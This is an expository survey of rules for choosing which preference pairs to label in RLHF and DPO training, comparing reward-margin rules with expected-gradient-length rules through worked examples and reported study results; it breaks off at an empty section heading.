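# Choosing which human preference pairs to label: rules based on current reward and rules based on expected parameter change

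## Preference labels and the parameter update each one causes

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of the models' own output. Usually, an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. The prompt and its two responses are a preference pair, and the annotator's mark is its label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the labels to fit a reward model, which gives a response a score meant to predict human preference, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model.

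A language model can generate almost unlimited pairs of responses, but labelling each pair takes a person's time. A selection rule scores the unlabelled pairs, and annotators label the highest-scoring ones. Some rules compute the score from the rewards that the current model gives the two responses. Others use derivatives to estimate how a label would change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A short formula for the effect of a single label on the parameters connects the two families.

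### Why labels are scarce

Price estimates for human labels are rough. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 to $1.55. They divided the $60,000 or more that Ganguli and colleagues reported spending on crowdworkers in 2022 by the roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples it bought, so the estimate covers only annotators' labour. They paid between one and two cents for each synthetic pair, which one language model writes and another judges.

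With a gap that wide, a developer might buy synthetic labels instead. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human or synthetic labels and found that, for equal money, human data never won on helpfulness. Human labels worth $13,000 did beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models on helpfulness, but for none on summarization. A language model judged these comparisons, though it agreed with the two authors who checked it about as often as they agreed with each other. The study compares sources of labels, not ways of choosing pairs, but it shows how limited a small budget for human labels is. A thousand dollars buys 769 human-labelled pairs. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate on summarization fell from 0.41 to 0.20 after training on 230 such pairs, and it took about 6,000 to recover.

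Time per label varies more than price estimates suggest. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how to simulate individual evaluators, people took 56 to 57 seconds to make a simple categorical judgement, excluding idle pauses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long responses to a deliberately difficult question about a source document. Five hundred labels would take about eight hours at the first rate and 58 at the second.

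The labels are also noisy. When all four of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators judged the same 100 items, their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss κ of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). A second annotator might well have chosen the other response, so a rule that selects for surprising labels will select some that are mistaken.

### The selection loop

Most work on selection rules follows the same cycle. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, set it out for DPO:

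1. Draw a large random batch of prompts and have the latest version of the model write two responses to each. These unlabelled pairs form the pool.
2. Score every pair in the pool with the selection rule.
3. Send the highest-scoring pairs to the annotator.
4. Add the labelled pairs to those from earlier rounds, and retrain.
5. Repeat until the label budget, the number of pairs that the developer can afford to have labelled, runs out.

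The number of rounds is the label budget divided by the batch size, so a budget of 500 labels in batches of 50 gives ten rounds. Muldrew and colleagues retrain from the original weights in each round, using everything labelled so far. This wastes computing, which they justify by assuming that labels cost more than retraining.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, use nearly the same cycle and make the same assumption about costs. In each round, their model generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs from which the rule selects 50. They generate new responses each round because a fixed set would become outdated as the model improved. Two rules that select different pairs in the first round therefore select from different pools in the second.

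Neither group paid people to label pairs during these experiments. Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 after a check on 50 pairs, in which it repeated its own verdict more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues used public reward models that others had trained on human preferences. Simulating the human is common, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) suggests that delays, interface design and unreliable answers may explain why. In such experiments, the scarcity of labels is artificial, and the labels contain a model's errors instead of an annotator's.

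### From two rewards to a probability

To learn from a label, a model needs some account of how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y). The margin Δ is the reward of the first response minus that of the second, and the probability that the first wins is

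p = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. This p is the model's predicted preference.

Because p depends only on the margin between the two rewards, adding ten to both leaves it unchanged, and comparisons can never reveal a reward's absolute level (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). The standard form also assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also by Liu, Shi and Sun, describes extensions that multiply the margin by a reliability factor for each annotator or fit separate rewards for different groups of annotators. The selection rules that Muldrew et al. and Lin et al. proposed use the standard form.

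Write Y = 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and Y = 0 if not. Training a reward model then means adjusting its parameters θ to make the observed labels probable, which amounts to minimising this loss for each pair:

ℓ = −Y log p − (1 − Y) log(1 − p).

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the labeler's choice, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

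DPO uses the same loss and gets its rewards from somewhere else. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual aim of RLHF: maximise reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before preference training. The best possible policy for that aim has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability π_ref(y | x) for each response, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy π:

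r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, but Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when their rewards are subtracted. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the first response 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model and the second response half as probable. Their implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, the margin is 0.37, and p is 0.59.

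At the start of DPO, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio and margin is zero and p is 0.5 for all pairs in the pool. A rule that uses only implicit rewards therefore cannot distinguish the pairs until some training has happened.

### The gradient of one label

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, the vector of its derivatives with respect to each parameter. For a preference pair the calculation takes two steps. The parameters affect the loss only through the margin, so first differentiate the loss with respect to Δ. The derivative of ℓ with respect to p is (p − Y) / (p(1 − p)), the derivative of p with respect to Δ is p(1 − p), and their product is simply p − Y. Then differentiate the margin with respect to the parameters and call the result φ. By the chain rule,

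gradient of the loss = (p − Y) φ.

The residual, p − Y, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how wrong the model was. If the model gave the first response a 95% chance of winning, the residual is −0.05 when that response wins, which leaves little to correct, and 0.95 when it loses.

The difference gradient φ is a vector with one entry per parameter. The size of each entry shows how strongly the comparison affects that parameter, and if the entry is zero, neither label changes the parameter. For a reward model, φ is the gradient of the first response's reward minus that of the second. For DPO, it is β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, because the reference model is frozen. Two nearly identical responses have nearly identical gradients, so φ is close to zero and either label would change the parameters very little.

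Rafailov and colleagues wrote the gradient with the winner and loser already known. In their version, the update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight that grows as the loser's implicit reward rises relative to the winner's. This weight is the size of the residual, which is 1 − p when the first response wins and p when the second does. In their experiments, a variant without the weight could make the language model degenerate. The form (p − Y)φ is equivalent, but it separates p and φ, which a developer can compute before labelling, from Y, which only the annotator can supply.

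The formula describes one step of plain gradient descent from the current parameters. Training takes many steps and mixes in other pairs, and Muldrew and colleagues restart from the original weights each round, so the gradient is a local approximation of a label's eventual effect on the parameters.

### Four pairs

A model with two parameters can illustrate how the pieces interact. Its reward is linear, a weighted sum of how fully a response answers the question and how polite it is. The parameters are the weights, currently (1, 0), so completeness raises the reward and politeness has no effect. For a linear reward, φ is the difference between the two responses' features, and training is logistic regression on these differences, as Liu and colleagues point out. The same is true of a real reward model if training changes only its last layer, except that there are thousands of features instead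 of two.

The pool contains four pairs:

| Pair | φ | Margin Δ | Predicted preference p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.953 |
| C | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| D | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.881 |

In pair A, the responses hardly differ. In B, the first response is far more complete than the second and equally polite. In C, it is a little more complete and much more polite, and in D, it is much more complete and much more polite. Because the second weight is zero, the margin equals the first entry of φ in every row, and the large differences in politeness in C and D do not affect it.

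For pair B, if the annotator prefers the first response, as the model predicts, the residual is 0.953 − 1 = −0.047 and the gradient is (−0.14, 0). If the annotator prefers the second, the residual is 0.953 and the gradient is (2.86, 0). The second gradient is about twenty times larger, but the label is unknown when the pair is chosen. With a step size of 0.1, the predicted label raises the first weight from 1 to 1.014, and the other label lowers it to 0.714. For pair A, the two possible gradient sizes are 0.10 and 0.12, so the label barely affects how far the parameters move.

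The signed update averages to zero when each of the two answers is weighted by the probability the model gives it. The expected answer raises the first weight by 0.14 with probability 0.953, and the surprising one lowers it by 2.86 with probability 0.047, so the two cancel. This holds for every pair, because the average of p − Y is zero if Y equals 1 with probability p. A rule based on expected parameter change therefore has to average something other than the signed update, such as its size.

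### Ranking, movement and improvement

A developer looking at an unlabelled pair might ask how the model currently ranks the two responses, how far a label would move the parameters, or whether that movement would improve the model. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering each one requires different information.

Δ and p determine the current ranking, without any label or derivative. For B, the model is 95% confident that the first response is better. How far the parameters move depends on both factors of the gradient and on the label. Whether the movement helps depends on what annotators actually prefer, which neither p nor φ contains.

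Suppose annotators value politeness as much as completeness, so the correct weights are (1, 1). On pair B, they choose the first response 95.3% of the time, exactly as the model predicts, because the two responses are equally polite. Over many annotators, the updates from B therefore average to zero. B can still cause the largest single update of the four pairs. This happens when an annotator disagrees with the model, about one time in twenty, and it moves a correct weight away from its correct value. On pair C, annotators choose the first response 92.4% of the time, while the model predicts 62.2%. The average update is the difference times φ, or (0.15, 0.60), so it mostly changes the weight that is wrong. In general, if annotators choose the first response with frequency q and the model predicts p, the average update is (q − p)φ. A developer knows p and can compute φ, but needs labels to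 estimate q.

Kaufmann and colleagues' survey of RLHF makes a similar distinction among older criteria from active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose which examples to label. It separates uncertainty in the model's predictions from expected model change, and lists expected error reduction as another criterion.

The contrast between rules based on current reward and rules based on expected parameter change comes largely from Lin and colleagues' objection to the rule proposed by Muldrew and colleagues, which favours pairs with a large absolute margin. Lin and colleagues argue that such a score "only captures the current model's confidence in ranking the two responses" and does not measure how a label would improve the model after an update. Their own method, ActiveDPO, scores a pair by the length of φ after discounting directions that earlier pairs have covered,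 and they call it "more forward-looking".

Muldrew and colleagues had also argued from the update, however. They reasoned from the weight in the DPO gradient that pairs with large margins would produce large gradients early in training, when the implicit reward is often wrong. In terms of (p − Y)φ, each method uses one factor. The margin determines the two values that the residual, p − Y, could take, but leaves out φ. The ActiveDPO score measures φ and leaves out the residual, so two pairs with the same φ would get the same score even if the model could predict one label almost perfectly and gave even odds on the other.

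## Choosing pairs by the current reward difference

The simplest selection rules use only the current margin, Δ, and need no derivatives. Nobody knows which response is the winner until an annotator has labelled the pair, so these rules rank pairs by the margin's absolute size, |Δ|.

Some researchers label the pairs with the largest margins, hoping to find confident predictions that are wrong. Others label the pairs with the smallest margins, because the model's predictions are least certain there. Of the four example pairs, the largest-margin rule picks B, with a margin of 3, and the smallest-margin rule picks A, with a margin of 0.2.

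### Largest margins first

Muldrew and colleagues call their method Active Preference Learning. The full version filters prompts first and then pairs. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the average of their negative log-probabilities estimates the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible responses. Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, prompts that call for long responses also tend to score high. The first filter keeps the high-entropy prompts. The model then writes two responses to each of these, and the second filter keeps the pairs with the largest |Δ|.

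On a summarization task, each round started with 8,192 prompts, kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy, and sent 128 pairs for labelling. With eight sampled responses per prompt, the entropy filter alone requires about 65,000 generated responses for each round of 128 pairs.

Muldrew and colleagues expected the implicit reward to be wrong more often on high-entropy prompts. They wanted pairs with large margins because a confident error leaves a large residual. But a confident correct prediction leaves almost no residual, and a tie always leaves 0.5. So large-margin pairs produce larger residuals than ties on average only if the model does worse than guessing and is wrong about more than half of them.

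A better defence of the rule is that labelling pairs with large margins can correct an overconfident model, even one that is right only half the time. If annotators split evenly on pairs where the model is 95% confident, the average update, (q − p)φ, is −0.45φ, which moves the margin towards zero. If they split evenly on pairs where the model's probability is also 50%, the average update is zero.

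The experiments used two small models. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters completed film reviews, with the aim of making them positive, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and also judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. It compared the reviews with those of the untrained model and the summaries with summaries written by people. The win rates are averages over nine random seeds:

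| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries | 128 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
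| Summaries | 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The standard errors run from 0.003 to 0.017, so many of the smaller differences mean little. The clearest gain is on reviews at 256 labels, where the margin rule led random selection by six points. Random selection needed 512 labels to slightly exceed the margin rule's result at 256. By 768 labels the lead had shrunk to two points. On summaries, the margin rule's lead reached four points at 512 labels. Adding entropy to the margin rule helped a little on reviews but not consistently on summaries, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

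They also checked the selected pairs against GPT-4's labels. Random selection gave a fairly even spread of predicted preferences, while the margin rule selected many pairs that the model had confidently ranked the wrong way. This fits their explanation, although any rule that selects confident predictions will find confident errors if the model makes them. They did not test selecting near-ties, the pairs with the smallest margins, so their results support choosing large margins over random selection but not over near-ties.

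### Smallest margins first

Uncertainty sampling, an old idea in active learning, requests labels for the cases the model is least certain about. For preference pairs, these are the cases with p near 0.5 and a margin near zero.

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested both ends of the ranking. They first trained Llama-3-8B with supervised learning and a round of DPO, using 10,000 examples, so that the implicit reward already contained some information about preferences when selection began. The model then wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. PairRM, a public reward model, replaced human annotators.

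A developer can apply a margin rule within each prompt, to choose one of the 28 possible pairs among eight responses, or across prompts, to choose which prompts to label. Yang and colleagues tested the largest margins, the smallest margins and random selection at each level, while choosing at random at the other. They compared the trained models' responses with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, using PairRM and GPT-4 as judges. At both levels, choosing the smallest margins worked better than random selection, and choosing the largest worked worse.

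In the comparison across prompts, both rules select the same 20,000 pairs once the label budget covers the whole pool. The largest-margin rule leaves the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins until last, and adding them raised the win rate sharply. Under the smallest-margin rule, the win rate fell when the last 5,000 pairs, which had the largest margins, were added.

Yang and colleagues also found that the model's ranking agreed with PairRM's on 54% to 55% of the small-margin pairs and 61% to 63% of the large-margin pairs. The model was wrong on more than a third of the pairs it was surest about, so Muldrew and colleagues were right to expect many confident errors. Training on the large-margin pairs still gave worse results than training on random ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to pairs it was already confident about.

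The advantage persisted over three rounds of 5,000 labels each. With random selection, the model improved for a round or two and then got worse, while with the smallest-margin pairs it improved in every round. A separate test divided 30,000 prompts among three rounds in different proportions. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model that used the most prompts in the first round had the highest win rate, 13.5%, and the one that used the fewest had the lowest, 12.1%. With PairRM as the judge, equal rounds did slightly better than the other splits.

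### Filtering pairs that already have labels

Several studies that seem relevant to this dispute instead examine which pairs to discard from an already labelled dataset. Filtering can save computing and remove bad data, but it doesn't reduce the amount of annotation. The developer also knows which response won, so the margin can be signed by subtracting the loser's reward from the winner's. A signed margin of −3 identifies a confident error, whereas an unlabelled pair with |Δ| = 3 could be a confident error or a confident success.

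The difference matters for Qi, Xu and Jin (2025). In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, they sort labelled pairs by signed margin and keep the lowest tenth. They describe these pairs as boundary cases on which the model is uncertain, and argue that smaller margins produce larger gradients. Among correctly ranked pairs, this is true of the residual, which has size 0.5 at a margin of zero and shrinks as the margin grows. For misranked pairs, however, the residual grows from 0.5 towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this but treat negative margins as undesirable and leave them out of the argument.

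Qi and colleagues sort pairs by the numerical value of the margin, so the most confidently misranked pairs come first. If the model that computes the margins misranks more than a tenth of the dataset, the selected tenth contains only misranked pairs. Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find such pairs by looking for large margins, but Qi and colleagues can find them reliably because they have the labels.

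They computed the margins with one pair of Llama-3 models, from before and after preference training, and trained other models on the selected data. Across four datasets, reward models trained on the selected tenth scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on a random tenth. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. Training on the full dataset still gave a higher overall score for three of the four datasets. For language models trained with DPO, selection raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length, by 0.9 to 1.3 points over a random tenth.

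However, on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the selected tenth did worse than the random tenth for three of the four datasets. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest margins gave a score of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the selected tenth of another dataset, Skywork, which gave 75.9%. Many of the pairs with the most negative margins may instead be mislabelled.

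Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of harm at that end in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. For each of 5,000 labelled pairs, they estimated how much a training step on it would reduce the loss on a separate set of pairs. They split the pairs into thirds by this estimate, called influence, and continued DPO on each third. Training on the lowest third increased the loss on test pairs, and training on the highest third reduced it at first and then increased it. Only training on the middle third reduced it steadily.

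Influence rose with the signed implicit margin (the correlation was 0.67 on a Llama model with about a billion parameters), so the confidently misranked pairs that Qi and colleagues select first would tend to fall in the harmful third. This discrepancy may arise because Zhang and colleagues computed margins with the small model they were training, while Qi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished preference training. A strong model's errors may be more instructive than a weak one's. The two groups also disagree about whether it matters which model computes the margins. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can benefit one model and harm another, whereas Qi and colleagues got similar scores on Skywork, from 74.9% to 75.9%, using three different sets of models to compute the margins.

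### Margins from a separate reward model

All of the margins so far are implicit, meaning they come from the probabilities of a DPO-trained model. A developer can also use a separate reward model to compute what researchers call an explicit margin. The explicit margin estimates how much better one response is than the other, while the implicit margin of the model in training shows how much of that difference the model has learned. A developer can therefore prefer both large explicit margins and small implicit ones without contradiction.

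Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two. Their starting point is the relation between reward and policy in DPO. For the best possible policy, the implicit margin of every pair equals its true reward margin, so the gap between them measures what the model still has to learn about the pair. Nobody has access to the true reward, so they substitute a reward model r. With r̂ for the implicit reward, their alignment potential is

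M_AP = |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)| − |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|.

The score is high when the reward model finds one response clearly better and the model in training hardly distinguishes them.

The absolute values protect against errors in the reward model. In one pair from the paper's data, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's margin was 5.5 in favor of the correct answer. With signed margins, the gap would be 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and the pair would be rated extremely valuable. With absolute values, the gap is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. However, the metric also gives low scores to pairs on which the reward model is right and the language model has a large margin in favor of the wrong answer.

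Huang and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential from each of two existing datasets, about 24,000 pairs each, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on them. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 2.5 and 6.2 points. On Arena-Hard, another test of general instruction following, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by alignment potential also did better than selecting only by large explicit margins or only by small implicit margins.

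The balance between the rule's two terms depends on β, which scales the implicit reward and which the developer has to tune. As β shrinks, the ranking gets closer to putting the pairs with the largest explicit reward margins first, and as β grows, it gets closer to putting those with the smallest implicit reward margins first.

They also prove that sampling the pairs with the largest gap reaches a given error in fewer than half as many steps as uniform sampling. The proof assumes access to the true reward and gives each combination of prompt and response its own parameter, so a label for one prompt gives no information about any other. It also uses the gap between signed margins, which they dropped in the practical metric. The result supports training where the model is furthest from correct, but gives little evidence about how well M_AP finds those pairs in a language model.

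Swapping the two responses does not change M_AP, so a developer could compute it before paying for any labels. In these experiments, though, the same reward model supplied both the explicit margins and the labels. A developer who trusts a reward model that much has less need of annotators, so the developers who need annotators most also have reason to doubt the margins.

Other papers favour intermediate differences. *AIR* (2025) recommends pairs whose quality scores differ by 2 or 3, with both responses scoring at least 8, to balance clear preferences against coverage. *Active Reward Modeling* (2025), which concerns selection before labelling, also favours moderate reward differences. By contrast, *ActiveUltraFeedback* proposes two methods that select pairs with large predicted gaps in quality.

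### Near-ties and unreliable labels

A margin near zero can mean that the model has not yet learned what distinguishes two responses, or that people have no preference between them. A label helps in the first case but is close to random in the second. A developer cannot tell which case applies from the model's rewards alone.

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined how reliable the labels are by having GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and were sorted into fifths by the absolute difference between the rewards that a trained reward model gave the two responses. In the fifth with the smallest differences, GPT-4 gave the same judgement all twelve times on fewer than 40% of the pairs, and it matched the human label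 less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest differences, its twelve judgements agreed on more than half of the pairs, and it matched the human label 83% of the time.

Their reward model had trained on the whole dataset, including these pairs, so its near-ties were more likely to be real than those of a model at the start of training. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the smallest-margin rule. Collecting more labels for each pair would be expensive, because when annotators are evenly split, estimating the split to within ten percentage points takes 34 labels for 75% confidence and 97 for 95%.

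Lin, Lu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for choosing pairs with large margins. If annotators would choose one response 60% of the time, the ideal loss would weight the two possible labels 0.6 and 0.4. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the actual loss weights the two labels 1 and 0. The researchers derive an expression for the mean squared difference between the ideal and actual losses, and conclude that it is smallest when margins are large and similar to one another.

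For a pair in which the favoured response won, the difference between the losses has size (1 − p)Δ. The derivation is weak where Lin, Lu and colleagues average the squares of 1 − p and Δ separately, although p depends on Δ. The product is zero at a tie, where the loss is the same whichever response wins, and it rises to a peak at a margin of about 1.3 before declining. By this measure, ties are harmless. Their conclusion is easier to defend with gradients. Using one label in place of the true frequency changes the residual by 0.5 when annotators are evenly split, and usually by only 0.05 when 95% of them agree.

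To apply the idea, they train a reward model on all the labels, discard pairs with small margins, and train again. They report better alignment after reinforcement learning with three open models, and similar conclusions for DPO. However, the developer still has to pay for the discarded labels. Selecting pairs with large margins before labelling would avoid this expense, but the margins would have to come from a model that has not yet seen those labels.

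### Why the findings conflict

Yang and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Muldrew and colleagues to timing. Muldrew and colleagues started from a model with no preference training and collected at most 768 labels. At that stage, confident errors should be common, and a few large updates can change the model a lot. Yang and colleagues began selecting pairs after training on 10,000 examples. If they are right, pairs with large margins are useful early in training and pairs with small margins are useful later.

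That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in model size, task, source of labels and how selective the rules were. Muldrew and colleagues took the top 3% to 6% of each pool, while Yang and colleagues took half in their three-round experiment. Muldrew and colleagues did not test small margins, and Yang and colleagues did not test either rule on an untrained model. Neither experiment shows a point where the better rule changes.

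The choice of annotator may matter more. PairRM applies the same fixed standard to every pair, so its labels on near-ties are more consistent than people's. Yang and colleagues' experiment therefore leaves out much of the noise that is a reason to avoid pairs with small margins. They also assume that every label costs the same, though they acknowledge that some pairs are harder to judge. If people take longer over close calls, they would label fewer near-ties than easy pairs in the same number of hours.

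The four example pairs suggest why we should not expect either rule to work better everywhere. Suppose again that annotators value politeness as much as completeness. The largest-margin rule selects B first, and the average update from B is zero. The smallest-margin rule selects A first. Annotators choose A's first response 57% of the time and the model predicts 55%, so the average update from A is also close to zero, at about (0.005, 0.002).

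With a budget of two labels, the largest-margin rule adds D, giving an average update of (0.20, 0.20), and the smallest-margin rule adds C, giving (0.15, 0.60). The smallest-margin rule chooses C for its small margin, but C is the most useful pair in the pool because its responses differ greatly in politeness, which the margin does not reflect.

### When every margin is zero

At the start of DPO, every implicit margin is zero, so neither rule can rank the pairs (the cold-start problem). In the example, if the weights were (0, 0), all four pairs would have the same p, although their difference gradients would differ as much as before.

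In Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, the margin rule did no better than random selection in the first round of 128 labels. They explain that the initial model has no information yet about the annotator's preferences. Its margins are all equal, so the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. This round used a quarter of the 512 labels for summaries and a sixth of the 768 for reviews. The entropy filter can rank prompts from the start because it uses only the language model's probabilities, but it made no clear difference in that round either.

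Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by training on labelled data before they began selecting, and Qi and colleagues by using models that had already gone through preference training. Huang and colleagues instead used the reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. This reward is β times the average log-probability per token, so it differs between responses from the start. Before any preference training, however, it measures how probable each response is under the model, not how much people would like it. A developer with no labels and no suitable existing model can label a random first batch and apply a margin rule from the second round onwards.

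## Choosing pairs by the expected size of the gradient

Rules based on expected model change use the difference gradient φ, which margin rules leave out, to estimate how far a label would move the parameters. Annotators then label the pairs with the largest expected movement.

The movement also depends on which response the annotator prefers, so any such rule needs a probability for each possible label. The choice of these probabilities can change the ranking of pairs as much as φ does.

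### An older rule from text labelling

Expected gradient length first appeared in *Multiple-Instance Active Learning*, by Settles, Craven and Ray. *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (Settles and Craven, 2008) adapted it to models that tag each word of a text, for example as part of a person's or an organisation's name. The rule takes the model's 15 most probable taggings, computes the gradient that the new example would add if each were correct, and averages the lengths of these gradients, weighted by the taggings' probabilities. It can ignore the gradient from the existing training data because that gradient is close to zero once training has converged.

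They compared fifteen selection rules on eight datasets, starting each run with five labelled texts and adding up to 150 more in batches of five. They scored each rule by the area under its learning curve, which could be at most 150. Random selection averaged 83.1. Expected gradient length averaged 90.0 and scored higher than random selection on seven of the eight datasets.

Least confidence, a much simpler rule, averaged 91.6 and beat expected gradient length on seven of the eight datasets. It selects the text whose most probable tagging has the lowest probability. With only two possible labels, it is the same as the smallest-margin rule. Rules of this kind scored tens of thousands of texts in under a minute, while expected gradient length took eight to ten minutes per query, and more than half an hour on the larger datasets. Settles and Craven called the performance of expected gradient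 length "mediocre" and thought the method probably not worth the extra computing.

Preference pairs avoid some of that computation. A text has a huge number of possible taggings, each with its own gradient, but a pair has only two possible labels, and both gradients are multiples of φ, so computing φ once is enough for both.

### Signed averages and average sizes

The two possible gradients of a preference pair cancel when each is weighted by the model's probability for the corresponding label, as they did for pair B. A model's probabilities for all the possible labels always add up to one, so a small change in its parameters can only shift probability from one label to another. For any model trained to make the observed labels probable, the signed gradient therefore averages to zero under the model's own predictions. A rule that used this average would give every pair in the pool the same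 score.

A developer can avoid this problem by averaging the sizes of the gradients, which cannot cancel, or by taking the label probabilities from something other than the model in training.

Write ‖φ‖ for the length of φ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two possible gradients have sizes (1 − p)‖φ‖ and p‖φ‖. Under the model's own prediction, the average size is

p(1 − p)‖φ‖ + (1 − p)p‖φ‖ = 2p(1 − p)‖φ‖.

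This is the expected gradient length of a preference pair. The factor 2p(1 − p) is 0.5 at a tie and 0.095 when the model is 95% confident. The score is therefore high when the responses differ in ways that affect the parameters and the model is unsure which is better. If the developer instead treats the two labels as equally likely, the average size is ‖φ‖/2, and the score no longer depends on p.

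The two versions give very different rankings of the example pairs:

| Pair | Length of φ | Average size, model's prediction | Average size, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| B | 3.00 | 0.27 | 1.50 |
| C | 2.06 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| D | 2.83 | 0.59 | 1.41 |

With the model's own prediction, the rule picks C, the most useful pair if annotators value politeness as much as completeness. With even odds, it picks B, whose average update would be zero. At the start of DPO, p is 0.5 for every pair, so the two versions agree and both can rank the pool by the length of φ.

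The rule picks C because the responses differ greatly and the model's prediction of which will win is uncertain. This does not require any evidence that annotators care about politeness. If they cared only about completeness, the current weights would be correct and updates from C would average to zero, but C would still have the highest score.

A large change in the parameters is not necessarily an improvement, so two papers look for a firmer justification for using expected gradient length. *Active Learning for Speech Recognition* (2016) derives it from the aim of reducing an estimator's variance. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) relates it to expected information gain, which is how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the parameters. The second paper uses the now common average of the squared length, which is p(1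 − p)‖φ‖² for a preference pair. It shows that, under a simplifying approximation, the information gain is roughly no larger than this average. Labeling a pair with a short expected gradient therefore can't provide much information, but a pair with a long one may or may not be informative.

### What makes a gradient long

A gradient can be long for reasons that have little to do with what the model needs to learn, such as the choice of units. Suppose the developer had recorded politeness on a scale ten times coarser, so that a difference of 2 became 0.2. The model could still represent the same rewards by using a politeness weight ten times larger, and its current predictions would not change because that weight is zero. But C's expected gradient length would fall from 0.97 to 0.25, below D's 0.42 and B's 0.27. The parameters of a neural network have no natural units, so there is no obviously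 correct scale. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) describes an alternative that measures the change in a model's outputs instead of its parameters.

Longer responses also tend to give φ a larger norm, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. For rules based on uncertainty, Settles and Craven argued against dividing by length, because a long text may contain more information. The versions that did divide by length often did worse than random selection. However, their annotators tagged every word, so a longer text supplied more labels. A preference comparison supplies only one label regardless of response length, and long responses take more of an annotator's time.

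Settles and Craven also warned that expected gradient length may waste labels on outliers, which would change the model a lot but have little in common with the rest of the data. They proposed multiplying a rule's score by the example's average similarity to the rest of the pool. Weighting an uncertainty score this way gave the best average of all fifteen rules, 92.2. They did not report combining this weighting with expected gradient length.

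### SHARP and the gibberish argument

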